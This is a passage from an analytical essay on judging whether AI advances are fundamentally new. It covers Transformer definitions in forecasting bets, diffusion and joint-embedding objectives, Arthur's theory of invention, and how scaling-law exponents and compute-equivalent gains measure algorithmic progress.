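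Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has a shorter rule based on token mixing, the process by which different parts of the input affect each other. A model is a Transformer if attention does most of this mixing. Linear attention counts as attention, but recurrence, convolution and state-space operations do not. For a hybrid, "most" means more than half, measured by the number of parameters in the relevant layers.

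*FG²-GDN* (2026) shows how these wordings work in practice. It describes experimental models of 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters that use the layer pattern of Kimi Linear, a hybrid from 2025. The pattern repeats three layers of linear attention followed by one layer of full attention in a memory-saving form. The full-attention layers don't use rotary position encoding, so the network gets its information about word order entirely from the recurrent updates in the linear layers. These models are far too small to lead any benchmark, so the only question is how to classify the design.

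| Wording | What the verdict turns on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Frankle–Rush wager | What the two men accept as "Transformer-like" | Undecided |
| Barnett's list | Whether recurrent updates can serve as positional encoding | Probably Transformer-like |
| Majority of token mixing | Whether the linear layers count as attention or recurrence | Transformer if attention, probably not if recurrence |

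The design easily meets the attention requirement on Barnett's generous list. He also requires positional encoding as a core component, and it is less clear that the design has it. He permits "variations in the positional encoding methods", and it seems reasonable to count the recurrent updates as one, but a strict reader could answer that the designers removed positional encoding.

The token-mixing rule can give opposite results for this design, depending on whether linear attention counts as attention or recurrence. Read literally, the rule counts it as attention, so every layer mixes tokens by attention and the design is a Transformer. But the lemma above shows that linear attention is also recurrence, which the rule excludes. If the linear layers count as recurrence, only one layer in four uses attention, and the design is a Transformer only if that layer has more mixing parameters than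 the other three together. The author's examples don't help much, since he excludes RWKV, which Hazy Research presents as a further step in a line of work on linear attention.

Someone writing a baseline can avoid most of this by specifying which layers it excludes. "Any layer whose memory of earlier tokens has a fixed size is outside the core" puts the hybrid outside the core, since three-quarters of its layers are of that kind, whereas "Any replacement for attention is outside the core" leaves the hybrid undecided. The author may not want such a strict baseline, but both sides will know what it excludes.

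### Changes of training objective

A designer can change the training objective and leave the architecture alone. Diffusion language models drop next-token prediction and, in their most common form, learn to fill in gaps. The training program picks a fraction r at random, hides about that fraction of the tokens in a text, and adjusts the network to give the hidden tokens a high probability. For a text of N tokens the error is

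L = −(1/(rN)) Σ log p(hidden token | all visible tokens).

Dividing by r keeps heavily masked texts from dominating the loss. The network uses the words on both sides of a gap, whereas a next-token predictor uses only the words before it. To generate an answer, a diffusion model starts with a row of masked tokens and fills in several per round, which can be faster than generating one token at a time.

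The formula looks much like the one for next-token prediction. Both add up the log-probabilities of missing tokens, but they differ in which tokens are missing and which other tokens the network can use. Whether this is a new objective or a variation on the old one is again partly a matter of wording. Rush told Potts that he wasn't sure whether a diffusion model built mostly from Transformer blocks would count in his bet. Barnett's list allows parallel decoding, so such a model could count as Transformer-like there. Under Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, diffusion language models count as a new architecture, but adding a mixture of experts does not.

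This last wording conflates the architecture with the training objective. *Efficient Diffusion Models without Attention*, which Rush later wrote with Yan and Gu, describes image generators that use the diffusion objective with state-space layers in place of attention. A diffusion model may therefore be a Transformer or not, so it is clearer to record the architecture and the objective separately.

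Diffusion language models have grown well beyond small experiments. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the Chinese company Ant Group, gives a scale of 100 billion parameters in its title. Google's Gemma family of open models now includes a diffusion version, described in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). It is less clear how much computation diffusion models need compared with autoregressive ones. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) re-examines an earlier estimate that diffusion needed about sixteen times as much in pretraining. It also cites a paper whose title claims that diffusion does better when data is scarce.

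Joint-embedding prediction is a larger departure. Yann LeCun, one of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, has promoted it as an alternative to predicting text or pixels. One network turns the visible part of an input, x, into a vector, and a second does the same for the missing part, y. A third tries to predict the second vector from the first. Training reduces

‖g(f(x)) − f′(y)‖²,

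where f and f′ are the two encoders and g is the predictor. In a video of a tree in the wind, for example, the network need not predict every leaf, because the encoders can drop details that nobody could predict. They can also cheat by giving every input the same vector, which makes the error zero and teaches the network nothing, so designers have to add something that prevents this collapse.

Of the three objectives, only next-token prediction is known to have produced leading general-purpose models, and developers usually train these further with reinforcement learning. Diffusion language models are in public use, but no leading developer has presented one as its flagship. Joint-embedding prediction is further from producing a leading general-purpose model, and its results are mainly in images and video. It is the most novel of the three by the test of form, but that is little evidence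 of how much it will matter.

### Where the test goes wrong

Some changes to a model's form hardly affect what it can do, and researchers sometimes intend this. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes work in which engineers take a Transformer, keep full attention in some layers, replace the other layers with linear ones, and train the network further to recover its performance. Choosing which layers to keep is difficult, partly because there are 134,596 ways to keep 6 out of 24. A perfect conversion would change three-quarters of the layers but leave the model's abilities the same, and a user might notice only that it costs less to run on long texts. The lower cost can matter a great deal, since a developer can spend the savings on longer texts or more training, but inspecting the network's form doesn't measure the savings.

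The more serious error is to miss a large change in ability because the architecture stayed the same. Rush and Frankle, who took opposite sides of the wager, both saw such changes. In a 2022 talk on what had changed about Transformers in five years, Rush concluded that nothing important had changed in the core structure. He said the innovations were in datasets, pretraining and various extensions, and that code from 2017 would still look much the same. Yet he also told Potts how startling he found the change in the models' behaviour over a short period. Frankle admitted on Latent Space that he had shrugged at GPT-2 and again at GPT-3, and had been wrong "again and again" about how useful next-token prediction could become as models grew.

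Finally, outsiders often can't apply the test because companies keep the designs of their best models secret. Barnett's question stays open until information about the architecture is available, which may never happen. When the facts are unclear, the token-mixing rule instead counts a model as a Transformer if its developers market it as one. This settles the question, but the answer then depends on marketing. The problem may get worse. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google to lead architecture research at OpenAI, according to 凤凰网科技's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), a Chinese news report. If his team finds a successor, OpenAI could use it for years without publishing the design, and outsiders would have to judge the advance by what the model can do and what it costs.

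## Telling a new principle from a new combination

Another test is whether a system works on a new principle or combines parts that already existed. The amount of change in the design doesn't show which, because a designer can replace most of a network's layers without a new idea or introduce one while changing very little. Economists who study technology have argued about this distinction for about a century, mostly using engines, radios and copiers as examples. Their work gives a usable procedure, although it fits software less well than machines.

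### Growth by combination

The economist Joseph Schumpeter held that economies develop through new combinations of existing things. *The Theory of Economic Development* (Schumpeter, 1934; first published in German in 1911) lists five kinds: a new product, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of materials and a new way of organising an industry. A merchant who found a new market for an old product was an innovator by this definition. Schumpeter did not judge ideas by their originality, but he did exclude gradual growth, remarking that adding more mail coaches never produces a railway.

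Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built this idea into a mathematical model. Researchers get new ideas by combining old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses existing varieties. With n ideas there are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs. If researchers start with ten ideas and every new pair yields another, they have 55 ideas after one round, 1,495 after two and more than a million after three. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, makes the same point with a child's chemistry set, whose possible mixtures outnumber the atoms in the universe. Real economies don't grow like this, because most combinations take work to try out. The main conclusion of *Recombinant Growth* is that growth is limited by people's ability to turn a glut of potential ideas into usable ones.

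If that is right, an advance that combines old ideas may still have been difficult, since somebody had to find that combination among an enormous number of useless ones. AI might also progress for a long time without any new principle. Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether recombination sustains growth or crowds out fundamentally novel ideas, and considers the existing evidence thin.

### Trajectories and links between parts

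In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi adapted Kuhn's idea of a paradigm to technology. *Technological Regimes* quotes his definition of a technological paradigm as "a pattern of solution to selected technological problems", based on particular scientific principles and particular materials. Each paradigm has its own standard of progress, and Dosi called the direction of advance within it a technological trajectory. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) measures progress in aircraft by characteristics such as speed, range and take-off weight. Cimoli and Dosi expect these characteristics to change in a regular way even when prices and market conditions differ, and they associate a break in the pattern with a radical change in the underlying knowledge.

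A break in a long trend is a reason to look for a new principle. The absence of a break is weaker evidence against one, because the first working version of a new technology often performs badly.

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, separate the ideas behind a product's components from the links between those components. This gives four kinds of innovation, which they illustrate mostly with electric fans:

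| | Same ideas behind the components | New ideas behind the components |
|---|---|---|
| **Same links** | Incremental: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Modular: a digital dialling device in place of an analogue one in a telephone |
| **New links** | Architectural: a portable fan | Radical: central air conditioning |

Henderson and Clark treat these distinctions as matters of degree. They use "architectural" only for how parts fit together, whereas a neural network's architecture also includes the parts themselves.

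They mainly found that new links alone can have very large effects. In the mid-1970s Xerox, which had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, faced competitors selling smaller and more reliable machines. These machines needed little new science, yet Xerox took almost eight years to bring out a competitive product and meanwhile lost half its market share. Similarly, RCA's engineers built a prototype of the portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but Sony took the lead in the market using technology licensed from RCA. So disruption is poor evidence of a new principle, as it was with ImageNet.

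### Arthur's account of invention

*The structure of invention* (2007), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, gives the most useful definition of a new principle. It defines a technology as a means to a human purpose. Every technology exploits a phenomenon, an effect that exists whether or not anyone uses it. A technology's principle is the idea of using that effect for its purpose. For example, the fall in air pressure with altitude is a phenomenon, and the idea of measuring altitude by measuring air pressure is a principle.

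Arthur calls a technology radically novel if it achieves its purpose by a principle that people hadn't used for that purpose before. Inventors usually borrow the principle from somewhere else, as they did for the jet engine.

Arthur counts the turbojet as a new principle for powering aircraft. In the 1920s designers wanted to fly faster by flying higher, where the air is thinner, but piston engines had trouble drawing in enough oxygen there and propellers had less air to push against. In 1929 the British engineer Frank Whittle considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a propeller driven by a turbine, and a jet of air from a fan driven by a piston engine, all of which came from technologies with other uses. He then thought of replacing the piston engine in the last scheme with a turbine. This gave him the turbojet, in which a gas turbine keeps air flowing through the engine and the backward jet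 pushes the aircraft forward. Arthur classes James Watt's steam engine as an improvement, despite its enormous economic effect, because Watt added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's engine and kept its principle.

Engineers can also improve a technology greatly by adding parts to it while keeping its principle. Arthur (2008), in *Technologies and Improvement*, calls this structural deepening. In a jet engine, turbine blades melt at very high temperatures, so engineers add a cooling system. The compressor has to work in varying conditions, so they add vanes to regulate the incoming air and a control system to adjust the vanes. The compressed air can surge backwards, so they add valves to release it and sensors for the valves. Whittle's 1936 prototype had a few hundred parts, while a modern aircraft engine has more than 22,000 and is 40 to 50 times as powerful. Arthur says engineers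 often keep adding parts until the returns diminish and a new principle arrives.

### A procedure for judging an advance

Arthur's terms suggest five steps:

1. State the purpose of the technology, and whether the claim concerns the whole system or one component. Each component is itself a technology with its own principle, so a new principle in the compressor needn't be a new principle in the engine.
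2. Name the phenomenon it uses and when people discovered it.
3. Name the principle by which it uses that phenomenon.
4. List the main parts and when each first worked.
5. Ask which of these were new at the date of the baseline.

The jet engine used a new principle but no new phenomenon. Its purpose is to power an aircraft, and its principle was new to aircraft. *An -ology of technology*, a review of Arthur's book in Issues in Science and Technology, names Newton's third law and the Bernoulli effect among the phenomena the engine harnesses, and both were centuries old. Turbines and compressors also existed already.

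The weak point is that the answer depends on how the principle is worded. "Push air backwards" is too broad because it describes propellers as well as jets. A very narrow description would make every model of jet engine a new invention. A reasonable rule is to include just enough detail to explain why the new technology escapes the limit that held back the old one. The description of a jet should therefore explain how it can fly where a piston engine cannot. It doesn't need to specify the type of compressor, since engineers later changed that and the engine was still a jet.

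### The ancestry of the Transformer

The Transformer's designers tested it mainly on translation. A few years earlier, a typical neural translator had two recurrent networks. One read the source sentence and compressed it into a single vector of fixed size, and the other wrote the translation from that vector. These systems translated long sentences poorly because the vector had too little room for them. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio used attention to let the second network look back at the whole source sentence. Both recurrent networks remained, so in Arthur's terms this was structural deepening, which means adding a part to get around a limitation.

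Other parts of the Transformer came from different lines of work:

| Part | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in translation | September 2014 | Lets the network look back at the source sentence |
| Residual connections | December 2015 | Add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train |
| Attention within one text | January 2016 | Relates the words of a text to each other, alongside recurrence |
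| Attention without recurrence | June 2016 | Helps judge whether one sentence follows from another |
| Layer normalisation | July 2016 | Rescales the numbers in a layer to a common average and spread |
| Translation with attention as the only link between positions | June 2017 | Removes recurrence from the translator |

Compared with a baseline from November 2016, only the last row is new. Even the removal of recurrence had a close precedent. In May 2017, researchers at Facebook published a translation model that kept attention but replaced recurrence with convolution, which combines neighbouring words. The Transformer also introduced several attention heads working side by side, but that refines an existing component.

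This ancestry is good evidence that the Transformer is a new combination. In Henderson and Clark's table, it is closest to an architectural innovation, because its designers mostly kept the ideas behind the components and changed how the components were linked. Attention was already on Christiano's 2016 list of ingredients.

The case for calling the Transformer a new principle is that it moves information differently. In a recurrent network, information about the first word reaches the hundredth through 99 successive updates, any of which may lose some of it. Attention connects the two words directly. Removing recurrence also lets the network train on every position at once. "A neural network that learns to translate from examples" is too broad a description of the principle because it doesn't explain how the Transformer avoids the limits of recurrence. The Transformer's designers replaced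 the recurrent network with attention, much as Whittle replaced the piston engine with a turbine.

The case that the Transformer used a new principle is somewhat stronger under Arthur's definition, if the purpose is translation. Attention without recurrence had already worked on pairs of sentences in 2016, but a principle borrowed from another purpose still counts as new under that definition. Christiano's criterion concerns a much broader purpose, something like learning to do intellectual work. At that level the Transformer and the recurrent network share the principle of using gradient descent to adjust a large network until its errors fall. The Transformer then looks more like Watt's condenser, a better component with huge consequences. So a sceptic who says that AGI needs "another Transformer" is asking for much less than one who says that it needs a new idea about intelligence.

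### If everything is a combination

One objection is that every advance builds on earlier work, so a determined critic could always call it a combination. Arthur accepts much of this. He writes that principles are "never invented from nothing", and quotes Kary Mullis, who invented the polymerase chain reaction for copying DNA, as saying that every step had been done already. Santa Fe Institute's *The Nature of Technology*, a summary of the 2009 book, describes invention as combining existing pieces to solve problems.

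In the interview *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) distinguishes recombining existing building blocks from occasionally capturing a newly discovered phenomenon, which can then provide further building blocks. X-rays are a clear example of such a phenomenon. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them by accident in 1895, and within two months he had circulated a picture of the bones in his wife's hand. Before that discovery, nobody could have made such a picture by rearranging lamps and lenses.

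But capturing a new phenomenon is too strict a test to use alone. The jet engine and the electronic computer would both fail it, and the computer would count only as a rearrangement of radio parts. In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, Arthur traces part of the computer's ancestry to the triode, a vacuum tube in which a small voltage controls a larger current. Engineers used triodes in radio, then as switches that could represent 0 or 1, and combined the switches into the logic circuits of early computers.

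Old parts can work together on a new principle. The steps in Mullis's polymerase chain reaction were familiar, but repeating them so that each round multiplied the DNA was a new way to copy it. Even if every part existed before, a judge can still ask whether anyone had used the principle for that purpose. Anyone who calls an advance fundamental should specify whether they mean a new phenomenon, a new principle or new links between old parts.

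### Breakthroughs in retrospect

Some people in AI doubt that scientific insight is really distinct from engineering. One of their examples is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It combined convolutional networks, learning from games against itself, and a search method that samples possible continuations of a game. Programmers had already used each of these in game-playing programs. On this view, combining them was skilful engineering, and people called AlphaGo a breakthrough only because it worked so well.

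Arthur partly agrees. He sees no qualitative difference between invention and ordinary design, though invention is usually harder. He also observes that people sometimes credit an invention to whoever solved its practical problems. By 1900 engineers accepted the two principles of powered flight, the internal combustion engine and the fixed wing. The Wright brothers solved the remaining problems of control, wing shape, engine weight and propeller efficiency.

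This is a good reason to distrust the word "breakthrough", but a judge can still distinguish a new principle from an old one. How routine or brilliant the work was doesn't determine whether it introduced a new principle. To reduce hindsight bias, a judge should take the statement of the principle from documents written before the advance became famous.

The opposing view is that some advances are held up by the lack of an idea. Judea Pearl's belief propagation, from 1982, is a method for working out probabilities in a network of connected uncertain quantities. It needs so little computation that people could have used it on the computers of the 1960s, or worked small cases by hand, which suggests that an idea was missing. Robert Gallager had published essentially the same method in 1962, for correcting errors in transmitted messages, but David MacKay and Radford Neal pointed out the connection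 only in 1996. So the missing idea was to use the method for probability problems in general. Arthur's definition would count this use as a new principle for its purpose, even though it links two known things.

The example suggests asking how long people had the necessary parts and machines before anyone made the advance. Courts consider a related question when they decide whether a patented invention would have been obvious to a skilled person. A long delay may mean that an idea was missing, or that nobody wanted the result. The delay was short for the Transformer. Layer normalisation was only eleven months old, and other researchers were already removing recurrence from translation models. The short delay favours calling the Transformer a new combination, and it is the main reason to call it a new principle only tentatively.

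### Whether improvement with scale is a phenomenon

Most software uses no newly discovered effect of nature, but Arthur's definition covers any repeatable effect "from nature, or logic, or behavior, or organization". The obvious candidate in AI is the fall in a language model's prediction error as developers add parameters, data and computation. This fall is regular enough that small training runs can help predict the results of large ones.

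If this is a phenomenon, the corresponding principle is to train one very large general model instead of a separate system for each task. The history would then resemble that of penicillin. John Tyndall noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1876, and others saw it in the 1920s, but Alexander Fleming was the one who clearly proposed a use for it, after he observed it in 1928. A usable drug took another 13 years. In AI, AlexNet's designers made their forecast in 2012, some years before developers first planned models around the benefits of scale.

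There are two good objections. First, Arthur says that a phenomenon exists independently of people and technology, but people have found this effect only in systems they built. Second, regular improvement is common. Arthur calls technological learning curves remarkably consistent, and Cimoli and Dosi expect regular progress within any paradigm. It would be odd to treat the improvement of jet engines, for example, as a phenomenon that jet engines exploit.

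The second objection doesn't account for how language models improve. Jet engines improved because engineers kept redesigning them, whereas a language model can improve when its developers keep the design and enlarge it. They can estimate the improvement before training the larger model, much as a builder relies on the known strength of steel. The first objection is harder to answer. It holds if the effect is peculiar to one design, but not if the effect comes from the statistics of learning, which people discovered rather than invented.

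Scaling is therefore plausibly a phenomenon in Arthur's sense. That would not make it a new insight under Christiano's criterion, because his definition of prosaic AGI already includes larger versions of existing methods. Anyone arguing that scaling is a new insight would have to point to something more specific than the benefit of size, such as the discovery that the benefit is predictable.

Experiments can help show where the effect comes from. If more computation improves very different networks at about the same rate, the cause is probably something they share, such as the data or the way they learn. If a new design makes error fall faster as computation grows, its designers have changed the effect itself, which is much stronger evidence of a new principle than a list of the design's parts.

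## Measuring a change in scaling exponent

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to data, that relates a model's error to its training computation, number of parameters or amount of training data. Its exponent determines how fast the error falls as developers add computation. A design with a better exponent gains a growing advantage over older designs, so progress could depart from the trends that forecasters extrapolate. Researchers can test for a better exponent by training models of several sizes, but they disagree about how often new designs have achieved one.

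### The formula

For models that share a training method and differ in size, the usual formula is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

- L(C) is the loss, the average prediction error per token on text that the model did not see in training.
- C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.
- E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited compute. No model can predict the winning numbers in a lottery report from the words before them.
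- A is a constant that sets the height of the curve.
- α is the scaling exponent.

The formula assumes that developers divide each compute budget well between a larger network and more text. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND.

Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α log C, which is a straight line. Changing A moves the line up or down, and changing α changes its slope. The exponents for language models are small. With α = 0.093, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss, L − E, and with α = 0.067 it removes about 14%.

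According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), these laws became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude. However, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that fits that leave out E dramatically underestimate α.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A compute-equivalent gain is the number of times less compute a new method needs to match an old one. Suppose the old method has constants A and α, and the new one has A′ and α′. E is the same for both because it belongs to the text. If the old method uses compute C, the new method matches it with the compute C′ that satisfies

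A′·C′^(−α′) = A·C^(−α).

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (A′/A)^(1/α′) · C^(α/α′),

and the gain is

f(C) = C/C′ = (A/A′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′).

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. If the exponents differ, the gain changes with scale. With α = 0.08 and α′ = 0.10, the power of C is 0.2, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. Two methods that showed no difference at 10^18 FLOP would show a 25-fold difference at 10^25, after seven tenfold rises.

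The measured gain also depends on which method's compute is held fixed. The formula above fixes the old method's compute and gives how much less the new method needs. If we instead fix the new method's compute and calculate how much more the old method would need, the power becomes α′/α − 1, which is 0.25 in the example. Over seven tenfold rises in compute, the gain then grows about 56 times instead of 25, even though the two lines are the same.

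### From the LSTM to the Transformer

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods had made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced that gain.

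The researchers started with ablations, in which they swapped one modern component for an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They used a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain in compute |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
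| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 times |
| A newer formula (SwiGLU) for the step between layers | 1.17 times |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 times |

These gains do not multiply. Their product, including the step from the best older architecture to the Transformer, is 21.7, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a total gain of only 7.9 times when they compared the complete old and new systems. For the changes made after 2017 alone, the product was 3.55, but they measured a gain of 1.33 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than the original Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit the engine, and an engineer judging by this test would overestimate how much of the progress in cars came from engines.

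The older architecture was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its hidden state keeps and forgets. Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models at a range of sizes:

| Family | Design | Parameters | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | One layer, mostly following a strong recipe from 2017 | 1.6 to 20.5 million | 0.067 |
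| "Retro" Transformer | The modern design with four components put back to their early versions | 1.6 to 29 million | 0.089 |
| "Modern" Transformer | Current standard components | 1.6 to 29 million | 0.093 |

The researchers trained all the models on the same web text in passages of 128 tokens and tuned the learning rate separately for each model family. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

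The compute gap between the LSTM and the Modern Transformer widened as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible level, the target used in the ablations, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. The two Transformers had almost the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes after 2017 as a constant gain.

They then extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The total gain over the LSTM came to 3,360 times, which is the product of three factors:

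- 352 times from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer.
- 3.7 times from a better division of compute between parameters and data.
- 2.6 times from everything whose gain they took to be constant. About 2 of this comes from published estimates for mixture-of-experts models.

Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. Two changes, replacing the LSTM and allocating compute better, account for 88% of the logarithm of the total gain. With only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold. On this account, most of the progress that seemed to come from many inventions came from these two changes, which became more valuable as compute budgets grew.

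The calculated gain depends on which model's compute budget is fixed. With the published constants for the LSTM and the Retro Transformer, the formula above gives a gain of about 230 times if 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the LSTM's budget, and about 1,400 times if it is the Transformer's. The reported factors of 352 and 3.7 multiply to about 1,300, so they appear to be based on the Transformer's budget.

The rate of progress depends just as much on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts models that all use the same method, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 times that of ordinary Transformers, and no model after the first involves a new idea. A forecaster who quotes an annual rate of algorithmic progress therefore has to name the reference method, just as a claim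 of novelty needs a dated baseline.

### Why published models show no change in slope

Ho and colleagues also looked for changes in the exponents and concluded that any changes were negligible. They used published results rather than new experiments, covering 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that had been tested on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older test collection. Their preferred formula gives all the models the same exponents and reduces the error terms by a constant proportion each year, so progress consists of parallel shifts. It implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

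They compared this with other formulas by leaving models out of the fit and predicting their results. A formula that allowed progress only through changing exponents had an average squared error of about 0.063, roughly as bad as assuming no progress. When a formula allowed both kinds of progress, nearly all the fitted progress came from the yearly shifts. But at its best this mixed formula had an error of 0.0486, the same as the preferred one, so the data give little reason to choose between the two.

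The most likely reason for the disagreement with Gundlach and colleagues is that compute and time rose together. The compute of notable models grew about 4.1 times a year. With the exponents for the LSTM and the Modern Transformer, the gain grows as C^0.28, so growth in compute alone would raise it by nearly 50% a year. Fitting a formula with a yearly improvement term will make this look like steady invention, even if the Transformer was the only invention. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap makes the two contributions hard to separate.

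Three features of their fit may also have hidden a change in slope:

- About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Ho and colleagues point out that the two best-known scaling laws for Transformers have similar slopes over most of this range, although their exponents are very different.
- The main formula has no irreducible loss. They added one as a check and got similar exponents, but its fitted value was zero, so the check hardly tested the point.
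- They let the exponents vary with the logarithm of the year. If this means the calendar year, the logarithm rises by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, which leaves the exponents almost no room to move.

Their estimate for the Transformer has the same limitation. They put its gain at 7.2 times, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, but they assume that the Transformer cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion at every size. They also quote an earlier study by Hernandez and Brown that found a gain of 61 times on a translation test. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. If the gain grows with scale, it has no single correct value, and these estimates need not conflict.

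Older experiments had suggested that changing the architecture shifts the scaling line without changing its slope. Gundlach and colleagues list a 2017 paper by Hestness and colleagues, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, among the studies that report little change in exponents between architectures. The Gundlach team's own results mostly agree. The choice of optimiser and the changes made to the Transformer after 2017 barely affected the slope, but Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs. A 2021 study of speech by Droppo and Elibol found the same difference.

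A controlled experiment gives better evidence about slopes than the record of published models does, because the researchers change the architecture and keep the text and tokens the same. The published record, however, includes large models. Neither shows how an LSTM would perform with the compute of 2023, and probably nobody will fund that experiment.

### A better split of compute

The 3.7-fold factor in the total comes from the Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger network. By their rule, ten times the compute means about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow about equally. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same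 compute and four times as much text.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain by treating the later law as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a network of about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens of text. The best division under this formula is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The old rule therefore produces a network that is far too big for the text it has read. Comparing the two rules at other budgets gives these gains:

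| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from the better split |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 times |
| 10^19 | 1.0 times |
| 10^22 | 3.4 times |
| 10^24 | 18 times |

The two rules nearly agree around 10^19 FLOP and diverge on either side. At very large budgets, most of the reducible loss under Kaplan's rule comes from training on too little text, so that loss falls roughly as C^(−0.076), compared with C^(−0.154) under the better rule. A researcher who fitted straight lines to results from large models would see the exponent double, and the gain would grow about 3.2 times for each tenfold rise in compute. The fitted effect of replacing the LSTM with a Transformer is smaller, at about 1.9 times per tenfold rise in the LSTM's compute.

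Yet developers had changed only the size of the network and the amount of text they gave it, not the architecture, the training objective or the optimiser. Later studies, which Gundlach and colleagues summarise, traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the test models, the omission of some parameters from the count, and a poor setting at the start of training. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reproduces much of the disagreement using Transformers with only two layers. The correction shows that a large scale-dependent gain can come from fixing a mistake. It was valuable, but it is hard to call it a new idea about how intelligence works.

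The size of the correction is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that it ranges from 1.75 times for models the size of GPT-2 to 4 times for Google's much larger PaLM. They compared each law's own prediction of the best loss, whereas Gundlach and colleagues evaluated both rules under the later law. Gundlach and colleagues also say they don't know which rule many developers followed. GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, which is close to Kaplan's advice.

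### Small changes that tilt the line

The most thorough recent experiment found that even a minor adjustment can change the exponent. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) divided a Transformer into opening, middle and closing groups of layers. In one variant, they added a step between the groups that rescales the running state and adds back the opening layers' output, using no extra parameters and almost no extra compute. In another, they also ran the middle layers more than once and deepened the network partway through training by adding trained copies of them.

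| Change to a standard Transformer | Gain at 10^18 FLOP | Gain at 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Extra layers alone | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |
| Rescaling step alone | 1.12 times | 1.25 times |
| Rescaling step, repeated middle layers and growth during training | 1.30 times | 1.55 times |

Chen and colleagues attribute the change in slope to a known weakness of deep Transformers. The running state gets larger as it passes through the layers, so each later layer changes it by a smaller proportion, and the last ones may barely change it. Rescaling the state lets those layers contribute. Larger models have more layers, so they should gain more. This explanation is plausible, but it is still a hypothesis.

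Their results also show how loosely people use the word "scale-dependent". In their experiment, the gain grew by about 6% for each tenfold rise in compute with the rescaling step alone, and by about 9% with growth during training as well. They call both an improvement in the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 for the two Transformers, which imply that the gain grows by about 10% for each tenfold rise in compute, or by a factor of about 1.8 over six tenfold rises. They call that scale-invariant. The two groups worked at different scales, but they gave opposite labels to effects of about the same size.

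Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models with a constant 2x gain. Tillman objects in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) that later studies found larger gains that grow with compute. One estimated a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP, and another a 20x gain at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates are far apart, but if either is right, changes in slope account for more than the estimated 88% of past progress.

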